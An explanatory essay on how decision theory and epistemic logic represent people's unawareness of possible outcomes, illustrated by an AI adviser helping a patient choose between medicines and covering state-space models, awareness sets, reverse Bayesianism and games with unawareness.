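# Representing human preferences over outcomes people cannot yet conceive

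## How does being unaware of an outcome differ from being unsure about it?

A person who is unaware of an outcome does not have it in mind at all, so they neither believe in it nor doubt it, and they give it no probability, high or low. The economist Burkhard Schipper describes unawareness as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information" in his handbook survey, *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014). Computer scientists and economists have worked on formal theories of unawareness since the late 1980s, and philosophers joined them more recently. The theory is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because a system that advises people or acts for them may plan over outcomes those people cannot conceive of.

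A simple medical choice illustrates most of the problem. A patient has to choose between an old medicine and a new one, with advice from an AI system. The patient knows of two possible outcomes, success (the illness goes away) and failure (it stays the same). The AI system can model a third effect of the new medicine, for which the patient has no concept.

Decision theory has a standard vocabulary for choices of this kind. An act is an option that the person can take, here one medicine or the other. A consequence is what the act leads to. A state is one way the world might be, in enough detail to settle which consequence each act would have. The states on the list exclude one another, and together they should cover everything that could happen. For the patient there are four:

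| | Both medicines work | Only the old one works | Only the new one works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Take the old medicine | success | success | failure | failure |
| Take the new medicine | success | failure | success | failure |

Utility is a number for how much the person values a consequence. If success has utility 100 and failure 0, these two arbitrary numbers set the scale for every other consequence. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the standard definition. The old medicine works with probability 0.6 and the new one with probability 0.8, so their expected utilities are 60 and 80, and the new medicine is better on the patient's own view.

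The adviser's calculation has one more term. Suppose the adviser expects the new medicine to cause the third effect in 20 of every 100 people, succeed in 64 and fail in 16. Suppose also that it agrees with the patient about the old medicine. If *u* is the utility of the third effect for this patient, the new medicine has an expected utility of 64 + 0.2*u*. This exceeds 60 only if *u* is above −20, meaning that the third effect is not much worse than a failed treatment. So the right advice depends on *u*, but the patient has never formed a view about the third effect.

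### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

The patient is uncertain about which of the four states is the real one. Decision theory ordinarily deals with this kind of uncertainty, and evidence can reduce it. A good clinical trial might raise the probability that the new medicine works from 0.8 to 0.9, but the table would still list the same states and outcomes. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She gives probability 0.9 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.1 to its not doing so. If she learns that a drought is coming, and she had already considered drought, she can revise those probabilities in the usual way. But she has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. She has assigned no probability to that possibility,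 so when she sees a moth land on a native plant, she has to redraw the table to include it.

People can also be uncertain about their own values. The patient might know what failure is but not how much it would matter. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, distinguish this from uncertainty about the world and point out that decision theory has much less to offer on it. It is still not unawareness, because the person can conceive of the outcome and is unsure only of its value.

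Giving an event probability zero is closer to unawareness but still differs from it, though readers of the economic literature have often suspected that the two are the same. The adviser has considered the possibility that the old medicine causes the third effect and given it probability zero, whereas the patient has not ruled anything out. Giving an event probability zero also means giving its negation probability one, but someone who cannot think of an event cannot think of its negation either. A person who can consider that a certain mould kills bacteria can also consider that it does not.

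Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, turned this symmetry into a test that uses only a person's choices. A buyer is considering a firm worth 100 that may face a lawsuit costing 20. Under contract 1, the buyer bears the cost and ends up with 80 if the lawsuit happens and 100 if it does not. Under contract 2, the seller bears the cost, so the buyer has 100 either way. Under contract 3, the seller also bears the cost, but the buyer pays the seller an extra 20 if there is no lawsuit, so the buyer has 100 with a lawsuit and 80 without one.

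An uncertain buyer prefers contract 2 to both of the others. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but turns down contract 3, which means paying 20 for nothing. A buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit is indifferent among all three, because without that thought they are the same contract. No assignment of probabilities produces this last pattern, since the lawsuit and its absence cannot both have probability zero. (Ordinary models with a single fixed list of states cannot represent such a buyer at all, which is why Schipper works with several lists, some richer than others.)

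The test has a practical limit, which Schipper acknowledges. Showing the buyer contract 3 may bring the lawsuit to mind, which ends the unawareness before anyone has measured it. An observer may still find evidence of it if the buyer chooses one contract over a second, the second over a third, and then the third over the first, because the third contract changed how the buyer saw the options. Such a cycle shows that the buyer became aware of something, but not what it was. An adviser who asks the patient "how bad would the third effect be?" faces a similar problem, and the patient may also not understand the question.

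A person can be unaware of an outcome because she has overlooked it or because she lacks the concept of it. Schipper's buyer probably knows what a lawsuit is but has missed a clause in a long document. Steele and Stefánsson deliberately count both conditions as unawareness. On their definition, a person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Someone who forgets about the effects on health when comparing careers is therefore unaware of them, as the early industrialists were of a global greenhouse effect, which they had no concept of. The conservationist is somewhere in between, because she has the concepts of a moth and a pest but has not put them together.

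The broad definition seems right for a theory of what someone will choose at a given moment, because a possibility that is out of mind does not affect the choice, whatever the reason. It is too broad for an adviser, because a reminder corrects an oversight but may not help a person who lacks the concept. "Oversight" is therefore worth keeping as a separate name for the milder condition, even though the boundary is blurred.

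### How the list of possibilities grows

Awareness growth happens when someone conceives of acts, outcomes or distinctions that they had not conceived of before. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model it by constructing states from the person's initial sets of acts and consequences, instead of taking the states as given. Each possible assignment of one consequence to each act is a state, so the number of conceivable states is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of acts. Two medicines and two consequences give 2² = 4 states, which are the columns of the patient's table.

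Their historical example of a new consequence is syphilis. Europeans knew about sexual intercourse and venereal disease, but they could not have considered syphilis as a possible result until it reached them after the discovery of the New World. The third effect would be the same kind of discovery for the patient. Three consequences and two medicines give 3² = 9 conceivable states. The adviser gives probability zero to the three in which the old medicine causes the third effect, which leaves six.

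A new act is a new way of reaching consequences that people already know. For example, when Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on December 2, 1942, electricity and explosions were already familiar, and nuclear fission was a new way to get them. If the patient heard of a third medicine that could also succeed or fail, each of the original four states would split in two, according to whether the third medicine works, giving 2³ = 8 states.

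The remaining kind of discovery is a new link between a known act and a known consequence. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, so Karni and Vierø treat the link as one the doctors could conceive of but gave probability zero. On this account, discovering a link moves probability onto states that had none but adds no conceivable states, so it is not growing awareness in the full sense.

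The example does not fit this account very well. Nothing in it suggests that the doctors ever considered the link and rejected it, and Karni and Vierø themselves write that the French "did not conceive" of it. That sounds more like an oversight, or like the conservationist's failure to connect moths with pests. Their construction cannot distinguish overlooking a link from rejecting it, because it treats every combination of a known act and a known consequence as already conceived, although real people do not think through all the combinations.

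Philosophers more often describe awareness growth in terms of expansion and refinement. Expansion adds a possibility outside the old set, and refinement splits an old possibility into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson use the example of a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat, and who has considered only whether the rent will go up or not. The thought that the landlord might sell, so that the flat is no longer for rent, is an expansion. When the tenant then realises that interest rates may rise, each of the existing possibilities divides into one with higher rates and one without, which is a refinement. In Karni and Vierø's terms, new consequences expand the set of states and new acts refine it. (Their rule for both cases, reverse Bayesianism, leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged.)

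Splitting a known outcome into more specific ones (refinement) can matter as much as adding new outcomes (expansion). London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange and think they can only divide it or fight over it. The arborist and the baker then notice that "divide it" could mean several divisions, including one where the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind. Both prefer this to a generic split, but neither had valued it before because neither had distinguished it from other divisions.

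Whether a discovery is an expansion or a refinement depends on what the old description covered. The patient's "failure" means that the illness stays as it was, which excludes the third effect, so learning of that effect is an expansion. If "failure" had meant "anything other than recovery", it would have included the third effect, and learning of the effect would be a refinement. The table would then look complete, and the third effect would already seem to have a utility of 0. But the patient chose that number while picturing an illness that persists, so it is not a judgement about the third effect.

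### What a person's silence can mean

This kind of mistake is a risk for value learning, in which an AI system infers what a person wants from their choices, ratings or statements. One common method, inverse reinforcement learning, works from observed behaviour and assumes that the person acts more or less optimally, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The system must then extend what it has learned to outcomes on which it has no data, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats as a separate problem. Silence about an outcome is hard to interpret even when everyone has the relevant concepts. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table and whose demonstrations pass a laptop at all sorts of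 distances. They model each feature's effect on behaviour as how much the person cares about it multiplied by how reliably the person attends to it. If either is zero, the demonstrations look the same, so the robot cannot tell indifference from oversight. Unawareness is a third possible explanation, in which the person has no concept of the feature and so no settled degree of caring about it for the robot to recover.

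The explanations lead to different advice for the patient. An adviser that takes the patient's silence as indifference between the third effect and failure will set *u* to 0, calculate 64 for the new medicine against 60 for the old, and recommend the new one. If the patient would put the third effect at −50, the new medicine is worth 54 and the recommendation is wrong.

When people overlook a feature, the obvious remedy is to mention it, and some evidence suggests that this works. In a later study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), twelve people compared simulated robot movements, and the robot recovered their assigned objectives significantly better when it first named the feature it was unsure about. However, the participants had heard all the objectives at the start and already understood features such as how close a cup is to a laptop. The study therefore provides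 evidence about attention, but very little about people who lack a concept.

This raises three practical questions for the adviser. First, does anything in the patient's past choices support an estimate of *u*, or is there no preference to estimate yet? Second, when should the adviser defer, leaving the decision to the patient instead of acting on its own estimate of what the patient wants? If the adviser defers, the patient will take the new medicine because they are comparing 80 with 60, which leaves out a one-in-five chance of something else. Third, if the patient fully understands what they are told about success and failure and signs a form agreeing to the new medicine, it is unclear whether that counts as consent to the third effect.

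## How can a model describe someone who cannot conceive of a possibility?

A model of unawareness has to contain both the patient's view and a fuller one. Models of knowledge usually start with a list of states and describe what a person knows by which states they can rule out. This does not fit the patient well. If the list includes states in which the new medicine causes the third effect, a patient who cannot rule them out seems to have considered them. If the list omits those states, it matches what the patient has in mind, but nothing in the model shows that anything is missing.

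### Why a single list of states fails

In the standard model, Ω (omega) is the set of all states, and an event is any set of states, such as the set in which the old medicine works. In each state, the person considers certain states possible, and they know an event if it holds in all of those. *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the person knows event *E*, and ¬*K*(*E*) is the set in which they do not.

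Economists often also assume that a person who does not know something knows that they do not know it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, point out that this is odd for anything unforeseen. Someone having a house built may never think that city regulations could forbid the driveway. They do not know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say they know that they do not know. Other economists had therefore suggested dropping the assumption and treating unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one does not know it.

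An example with Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson shows what goes wrong. Watson wants to know whether anyone entered a house at night. The dog would bark at a human intruder, and the cat would howl at an intruding dog. If Watson hears either noise, he draws the right conclusion. If he hears neither, nobody came, but he fails to infer this and still considers all three states possible (a human intruder, a dog or nobody). In the silent state he does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he seems to be unaware of that possibility. But he is unaware of it only in the silent state, so the model treats his unawareness and the silent state as the same event. By the same test, he is aware of that event. The model therefore implies that he is aware of being unaware of a human intruder in particular, which makes no more sense than the driveway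 case.

Dekel and colleagues set out three conditions to exclude such results. *U*(*E*) is the set of states in which the person is unaware of *E*.

- Plausibility: *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*). Someone who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that they do not know it.
- KU introspection: *KU*(*E*) = ∅. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of *E* in particular.
- AU introspection: *U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*). Someone who is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it.

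A doctor working decades before AIDS was unaware of it in this sense, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

The standard model also includes a condition called necessitation, *K*(Ω) = Ω, meaning that the person always knows that one of the states on the list is the real one. This looks harmless, because it only requires knowledge of something trivially true. But it leaves no room for unawareness, and the proof is short. Suppose that in some state a person is unaware of *E*. By AU introspection, they are also unaware of *U*(*E*). Plausibility applies to *U*(*E*) as it does to any other event, so they do not know that they do not know *U*(*E*). But by KU introspection nobody ever knows *U*(*E*), so "not knowing *U*(*E*)" holds in every state and is the same event as Ω. The person therefore does not know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. In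 symbols:

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*¬*KU*(*E*) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅

Weaker assumptions about knowledge do not help much. Suppose people may fail to know Ω, but anyone who knows an event also knows everything it implies. A person who is unaware of something does not know Ω, and since every event implies Ω, that person knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also try assuming only that people know trivial truths about any statement they are aware of, such as "if it is true, it is true". Then anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

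Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty of modeling unawareness to two features of standard models. First, every statement is either true or false in every state. Second, two statements that are true in the same states count as the same event, so a person who knows or is aware of one also knows or is aware of the other. They would rather give up the first, because a state in a standard model describes the world for both the analyst and the person, and the person's description should leave out whatever that person is unaware of.

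### An objection to the result

In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) accept the proof but deny that it rules out standard models. Some states in a model represent situations the modeller wants to describe, while others only help to represent what a person cannot rule out. For example, an analyst studying rational people who doubt one another's rationality has to include states in which people are irrational, without predicting that anyone will be. The three conditions are reasonable for the situations the modeller wants to describe, but the proof applies them to every state. Fritz and Lederman construct a model with three states in which the conditions hold in the state of interest, the person always knows Ω, and the person is unaware of something.

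This is a good objection, but Fritz and Lederman also find a new difficulty. Most theories of awareness assume that someone who is aware of "not *E*" is aware of *E*, and that someone who is aware of "*E* and *F*" is aware of both parts. In a standard model, *E* is the same event as "*E* and Ω", so a person who is aware of any event is aware of Ω, and therefore of its negation, the impossible event. The impossible event is the same as "the impossible event and *F*" for any event *F*, so the person is aware of every event.

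Fritz and Lederman respond by giving up the assumption about "and". A person without the concept of a black hole can still conceive of the contradiction that there is a sheep and there is no sheep. In a standard model, this is the same event as there being a black hole and there being no black hole, so the person can conceive of that combined event but not of there being a black hole. This is consistent but inconvenient for an adviser, who has to know which sentences the patient will understand.

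They also distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. If awareness means attention, even plausibility fails, because people know that there are more than four stars in the universe without attending to the fact. Plausibility is more convincing for the patient, who lacks a concept. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) proposes a definition of knowledge intended to leave room for unawareness within the standard model, while the better-known repairs change the model itself.

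### Listing what a person can think about

The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern published one fix in 1988, ten years before the impossibility result. As Schipper explains, they keep a single list of states but give each person an awareness set in each state, which contains the sentences the person can think about. A person implicitly knows (or believes) a sentence if it is true in every state they consider possible. They explicitly know it if it is also in their awareness set.

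The sentences "the new medicine will cure me or it will not" and "the new medicine will cause the third effect or it will not" are both true in every state, so the patient implicitly knows both. Only the first is in the patient's awareness set, so the patient explicitly knows only that one. The impossibility proof no longer applies, because the model separates two sentences that a standard model would treat as the same event.

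Awareness sets are flexible enough to contain "*A* and *B*" but not "*B* and *A*", which might be useful for studying people who read only the top of a list of search results. Economists usually impose a stricter rule, under which someone is aware of a sentence if and only if they are aware of every basic statement in it. Schipper notes that this rule is restrictive, because people sometimes have several thoughts and fail to connect them. The conservationist who never thinks of her moth as a pest is an example. To represent her under the stricter rule, the modeller has to treat "the moth becomes a pest" as a basic statement of its own.

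Implicit knowledge is harder to interpret. Schipper compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is not aware of it. Some researchers describe implicit knowledge as what a person would know if they became aware, but Schipper objects that becoming aware can change the person's state of mind and so change what they know. So even if an adviser worked out the patient's "implicit beliefs" about the third effect, the patient might believe something different after hearing of it.

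### A separate space for each vocabulary

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) takes the approach that Dekel and colleagues favoured and lets some statements be neither true nor false in some states. It replaces the single list with several state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. A projection links each richer space to each poorer one by deleting the details that the poorer vocabulary cannot express. The spaces form a lattice, meaning that any collection of them has a poorest space at least as rich as all of them, and a richest space no richer than any of them.

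Two concepts are enough to show how this works for the new medicine: whether it cures the illness, and whether it causes the third effect. They give four spaces and nine states:

| Concepts available | States in the space | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cure and third effect | cure with third effect; cure without it; no cure with third effect; no cure without it | the adviser's view |
| Cure only | cure; no cure | the patient's view |
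| Third effect only | third effect; no third effect | a view that neither party holds |
| Neither | one blank state | a view with no relevant distinctions |

The adviser gives probability zero to a cure with the third effect, but can still express it. Suppose the real state is "no cure with third effect". The adviser considers states in the top space possible, while the patient considers only "cure" and "no cure", which are both in the poorer space. The patient is therefore uncertain about the cure and unaware of the third effect.

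The event "the third effect occurs" contains three of the nine states: "third effect" in the space with only that concept, and the two states in the top space that include the effect. Its negation contains the three states that explicitly exclude the effect. The remaining three are "cure", "no cure" and the blank state, where the question of whether the effect occurs cannot come up. Every state the patient considers possible is in this last group, so the patient neither believes in the third effect nor doubts it.

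This also blocks the impossibility proof. As KU introspection requires, the patient never knows that they are unaware of the third effect. But the negation of that knowledge now contains only the six states in which the third effect can be expressed, instead of all nine, so the patient can fail to know it while still knowing the event that contains all nine.

The lattice also represents what each party thinks about the other. The adviser can know that the patient is unaware of the third effect. The patient can represent the adviser only as someone who thinks about cures, because the patient's space has no states in which the adviser thinks about anything beyond them.

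Two people can each be aware of something the other is not, as in a later version of Schipper's example of a firm that may face a lawsuit. A share is worth $100 but would lose $20 if there were a lawsuit, which only the owner has thought of. It would gain $20 from an innovation, which only the buyer has thought of. If each gives an even chance to the event they know about, the owner values the share at $90 and the buyer at $110. Both want to trade at $100, and each thinks the other is indifferent. In standard models, people who start from the same probabilities cannot all expect to gain from a purely speculative trade if their willingness to trade is common knowledge. With unawareness they can, but the theory still restricts when they will trade. A tax of just $1 on the buyer is enough to prevent this trade, because the owner would then have to believe that the buyer also expects a gain.

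How well the lattice fits the patient depends on how the modeller describes the old outcomes. Every richer state has to project onto some state in each poorer space, so "no cure with third effect" becomes "no cure". This works because "no cure" is broader than the patient's original outcome of failure. The lattice therefore represents every discovery as a refinement, and a modeller who starts with an expansion has to redescribe the old outcomes more broadly. The probabilities would also have to change. If the patient and the adviser both started from the adviser's probabilities, and the patient's version left out the third effect, the patient would put the probability of a cure at 0.64 instead of 0.8.

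Schipper reports that Halpern and Rêgo proved that awareness sets and the lattice can express the same facts about knowledge and awareness, although they look very different. The proof assumes the stricter rule about basic statements and that people know what they are aware of. Under these assumptions, choosing between them is largely a matter of convenience, though the lattice has the advantage of containing each person's own view as a separate part.

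### Knowing that something is missing

The patient may well suspect that the adviser has thought of something the patient has not. KU introspection allows this, because it only excludes knowing which particular thing one is unaware of. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) gives the example of a family doctor who knows that specialists are aware of treatments the doctor has never thought of. To express this, Halpern and Rêgo add "there exists" to the logic of awareness. If *A*(*x*) means that the doctor is aware of *x*, the doctor can know that ∃*x* ¬*A*(*x*), "there is something of which I am unaware", without knowing of any particular *x* that they are unaware of it.

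In their first version, from 2006, people had to be certain either that they were aware of everything or that they were not. This was because every state used the same language and a person's awareness set was the same in every state they considered possible, so either something was missing from the set in all of those states or nothing was missing in any of them. The 2009 version removes this restriction by allowing different states to have different languages. The patient can consider one state possible in which their concepts cover everything and another in which they don't, and so be unsure whether anything is missing.

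Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, use this idea to model how awareness grows. They fill the gaps in a person's language with "shadow propositions", which stand for things the person suspects exist but cannot describe. Shadow propositions resemble the catch-all consequence, "none of the outcomes I can describe", but stand for statements instead of outcomes. When the person becomes aware of something new, they discard the states that have no shadow proposition to stand for it. In the remaining states, they replace a shadow proposition with the new one, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

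For example, suppose that the patient wonders whether doctors understand the new medicine well and whether there are effects that the patient has not thought of:

| | Nothing missing | One thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors understand the medicine well | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Doctors understand it poorly | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At first the patient gives probability 0.7 to the medicine being well understood. Hearing of the third effect eliminates the left-hand column, and the probability falls to 0.1/0.3, or one third. The patient has learned only that the third effect is possible, not whether it will happen, but this is already evidence about how well the medicine is understood. Halpern and Piermont reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule because the relative probabilities of the old possibilities have changed.

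Discovery can also make people less certain. If a state contains two shadow propositions, the person may not know which of them the new idea corresponds to, and has to divide the probability between the two interpretations. Halpern and Piermont do not say how to make this division. Their rule also does not constrain the new beliefs of a person who had given probability zero to there being anything to discover, such as a patient who was sure that success and failure were the only outcomes. The rule is therefore most informative about people who already had fairly detailed suspicions.

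### Games in which players see different trees

The patient and the adviser also act, and each may have to predict what the other will do. Game theorists draw such situations as a tree whose branches are players' actions or chance events. When some players are unaware of certain branches, the single tree is replaced by a full tree and smaller ones with branches missing. At each decision, a player's "information set" contains the positions that the player thinks they might be in, and these may belong to a smaller tree than the real one. In the full tree, three chance branches follow the new medicine, but the patient decides using a smaller tree that has only two of them.

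Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, ask whether Kuhn's theorem, a basic result of game theory, still holds in games with unawareness. A player can randomise by drawing a complete plan for the game at the start (a mixed strategy) or by randomising separately at each decision (a behaviour strategy). Kuhn proved in 1953 that in ordinary games, a player who forgets nothing they have known or done (perfect recall) can match any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy. With unawareness, a player cannot draw up a complete plan, because they may discover new actions during the game. Foo and Schipper therefore treat a strategy as a list of what the player would do in each state of mind, and other players can form beliefs about that list.

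They prove that perfect recall still guarantees a matching behaviour strategy if the game also meets a condition called nondelusion, which requires a player's information set to include a copy of the position they are really in. In one of their examples where this condition fails, a player is unaware that an opponent can move right. When the opponent does, the player can explain the resulting position only by supposing that the opponent played the middle action and that they themselves have already moved, which they have not. Perfect recall prevents players from forgetting their moves but does not rule out this kind of false belief.

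Nondelusion excludes an important case in which the patient suffers the third effect, mistakes it for a failed treatment, and then has to decide what to do next. The patient's smaller tree has no copy of this position, so the theorem does not cover this case unless suffering the effect makes the patient aware of it. Kuhn also proved the converse, that this kind of matching requires perfect recall. Foo and Schipper can recover the converse only by assuming that a player's awareness stays constant along every path through the game, which they admit is a strong assumption.

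These games assume that nobody plays an action of which they are unaware. Foo and Schipper discuss whether to relax this assumption about what counts as an action. Under it, the patient's action is "take the new medicine", and the third effect is a move by chance. Similarly, the French doctors in Panama chose to stand hospital beds in water, and the breeding of mosquitoes there was a move by chance, even though in another sense the doctors were breeding them. The assumption fits ordinary ideas of choice, but it means that the model never represents an unforeseen effect as something the unaware person did.

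### Who can draw the full picture?

Each of these models needs someone to specify the possibilities that the person cannot conceive. With awareness sets, the modeller has to write down the sentences that the person cannot think of, and Schipper points out that showing the model to the buyer of the firm would make her aware of the lawsuit. The modeller also has to supply the lattice's top space and the game's full tree. Even with shadow propositions, the modeller has to specify which real propositions a person is about to discover.

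Economists can usually provide this view themselves, because they know about the lawsuit when they write the example. If an AI system is the more aware party, it may be the only one that can. The adviser can write down all four states in the top space, whereas the patient can write down only "cure" and "no cure". The adviser's supervisors can check its model if they have the concept of the third effect. If they lack it, like the patient, they can say that the adviser may have thought of something they have not, but they cannot check whether it has described that thing correctly or listed everything the patient is missing.

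The adviser's own view may also be incomplete. Foo and Schipper define partial games, which describe the situation as it looks to a player with a given level of awareness. The adviser's model is best understood as a partial game that covers everything the adviser can conceive of, which may not be everything that can happen. The patient may have concepts that the adviser lacks, perhaps about what an illness does to their life. In that case the two are like the owner and the buyer of the firm, and neither can describe the full space without learning from the other.

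## How should beliefs change when someone becomes aware of something new?

Suppose the adviser describes the third effect to the patient, who now understands it. The patient formed their earlier beliefs while unaware of this effect and has to decide which to keep. Bayesian conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, does not settle this. Under that rule, a person who learns that something is true drops the possibilities it excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. But the patient's list of possibilities has grown, and the patient never gave the new entries a probability.

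### Keeping the old ratios

The most fully developed proposal is reverse Bayesianism. In Karni and Vierø's construction, a new consequence adds new states. On their rule, the old states give up probability to the new ones in proportion to what they already had. If *p* stands for the old probabilities and *p*′ for the new ones, then for any two old states *s* and *t* that the person thought possible:

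*p*(*s*) / *p*(*t*) = *p*′(*s*) / *p*′(*t*)

The patient gave the new medicine a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.2 chance of failure. If the patient now gives the third effect a probability of 0.2, success and failure must share the remaining 0.8 in the same four-to-one ratio. That gives 0.64 for success, 0.16 for failure and 0.20 for the third effect, which match the adviser's figures. A more cautious patient who started from 0.7 and 0.3 would end up with 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, keeping the ratio of 7 to 3. This process is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it runs ordinary conditionalisation backwards. If either patient later learned that the third effect was impossible, conditionalisation would return them to their original probabilities.

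Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences. They assume that the person maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and can compare imaginary bets on the states as well as real options such as the two medicines. Two further axioms connect the old preferences with the new ones.

The first is invariant risk preferences, under which a person's ranking of lotteries over old consequences stays the same. If the patient had also known of partial recovery and preferred it to an even chance of success or failure, they would still prefer it after hearing of the third effect. The old utilities therefore stay the same, with success at 100 and failure at 0. This is restrictive, because someone who hears of a frightening side effect might decide that staying ill is not so bad. However, it need not be a separate axiom. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty,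 Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) notes that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid derived it from the other assumptions.

The second axiom, awareness consistency, produces the ratio rule. It requires the person to keep their earlier ranking of any two bets that have the same result in every new state. Take a bet worth 30 units of utility if both medicines work (state *s*), and another worth 50 if only the new one works (state *t*). Each is worth nothing otherwise. The patient's probabilities for these states are 0.5 and 0.3, so both bets have an expected utility of 15 and the patient is indifferent. Both bets are worth nothing if the third effect occurs, so the patient should still be indifferent after hearing of it. This is possible only if the new probabilities satisfy 30*p*′(*s*) = 50*p*′(*t*), which keeps their ratio at five to three. The same argument works for any other pair of old states.

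A new act requires a slightly different rule. When the patient hears of a third medicine, each old state splits into a group of finer ones. Karni and Vierø use a parallel axiom, projection consistency, to preserve the ratios between the groups' probabilities. Since the groups cover every possibility, each must keep the probability its old state had. "Both medicines work" stays at 0.5, but the rule does not determine how much of that goes to the third medicine also working.

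When someone becomes aware of a new link, such as the one between bowls of water and yellow fever, the probabilities of states that already had some probability all fall by the same proportion, and the difference goes to states that had none.

### Where does the 0.2 come from?

The rule does not determine the probability of the third effect. The patient could choose 0.01 or 0.9 and still satisfy the rule, so long as success remained four times as likely as failure. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but deny that it is a special weakness, because ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting probabilities either. The comparison is a fair defence of the theory but helps less with prediction, because an observer can ask for someone's starting probabilities before any evidence arrives, but cannot ask the patient for the probability of the third effect without revealing that effect.

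Even with the 0.2 in place, some of the patient's beliefs remain open. The table shows the probabilities of the six remaining states under the rule, where *q* is the probability that the old medicine would succeed and the new one would cause the third effect:

| | New medicine succeeds | New medicine fails | New medicine causes third effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine succeeds | 0.40 | 0.08 | *q* |
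| Old medicine fails | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.20 − *q* |

The old medicine's chance of success is now 0.48 + *q*, which can be anything from 0.48 to 0.68. It was 0.6 before, and the patient has learned nothing about the old medicine. If *u* is the utility of the third effect, the new medicine is worth 64 + 0.2*u* and the old one is worth between 48 and 68. The patient should therefore prefer the new medicine if *u* is above a threshold, which could be anywhere from −80 to 20 depending on *q*.

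Chakravarty and colleagues close this gap by assuming act independence, which means that what one act would lead to is statistically independent of what any other act would lead to. The probability of a state is then the product of the probabilities of its parts, so someone who knows the probability of each new outcome of each act can work out the rest. Under this assumption, *q* is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the old medicine stays at 0.6, and the threshold is −20.

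Whether act independence holds depends on the acts. Chakravarty and colleagues think it plausible that the risk of polluting groundwater by fracking for gas is independent of the risk of a fire from importing liquefied gas. The risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex are not independent, because both depend on how common the virus is. Two medicines for the same illness in the same body seem more like the HIV case. The patient's original probabilities already violate act independence, since the patient gave probability 0.5 to both medicines working and independence would require 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

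Chakravarty and colleagues show that in such cases a person needs one more piece of information, in this example the correlation between the third effect and the old medicine's success. If the correlation is zero, *q* is again 0.12. So if reverse Bayesianism is right, an adviser could predict the ratios among the patient's old beliefs from the start. To predict the rest, it would also need to know how likely the patient thinks the third effect is and how they think it relates to the old medicine.

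### When the new possibility is evidence about the old ones

Philosophers have mostly objected to keeping the ratios between the probabilities of old beliefs fixed. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that becoming aware of a possibility can reasonably make one old belief more likely relative to another. For example, nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of special relativity, and when Einstein proposed it, they changed their relative confidence in different claims about the speed of light.

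In an everyday example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You had not thought of this possibility, and it makes an affair less likely relative to the two simply being good friends.

Suppose you assigned a probability of 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to friendship, and you now assign 0.5 to the party. If you divide the remaining 0.5 in the old ratio, an affair gets 0.4 and friendship without a party gets 0.1. But people who plan a party for you together are also friends, so friendship now has a total probability of 0.6, and the old ratio holds only among the cases with no party.

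Steele and Stefánsson call this weaker requirement awareness rigidity. A person's new probabilities, conditional on the truth lying within what they used to consider possible, should match their old ones. Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in the setting Karni and Vierø chose, where new states always exclude the old ones.

Awareness rigidity also faces a counterexample. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and will have picked something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. But awareness rigidity would not allow the probability of a thriller to change, because the discovery only splits the old possibilities into finer ones, so the truth certainly lies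 within what you used to consider possible.

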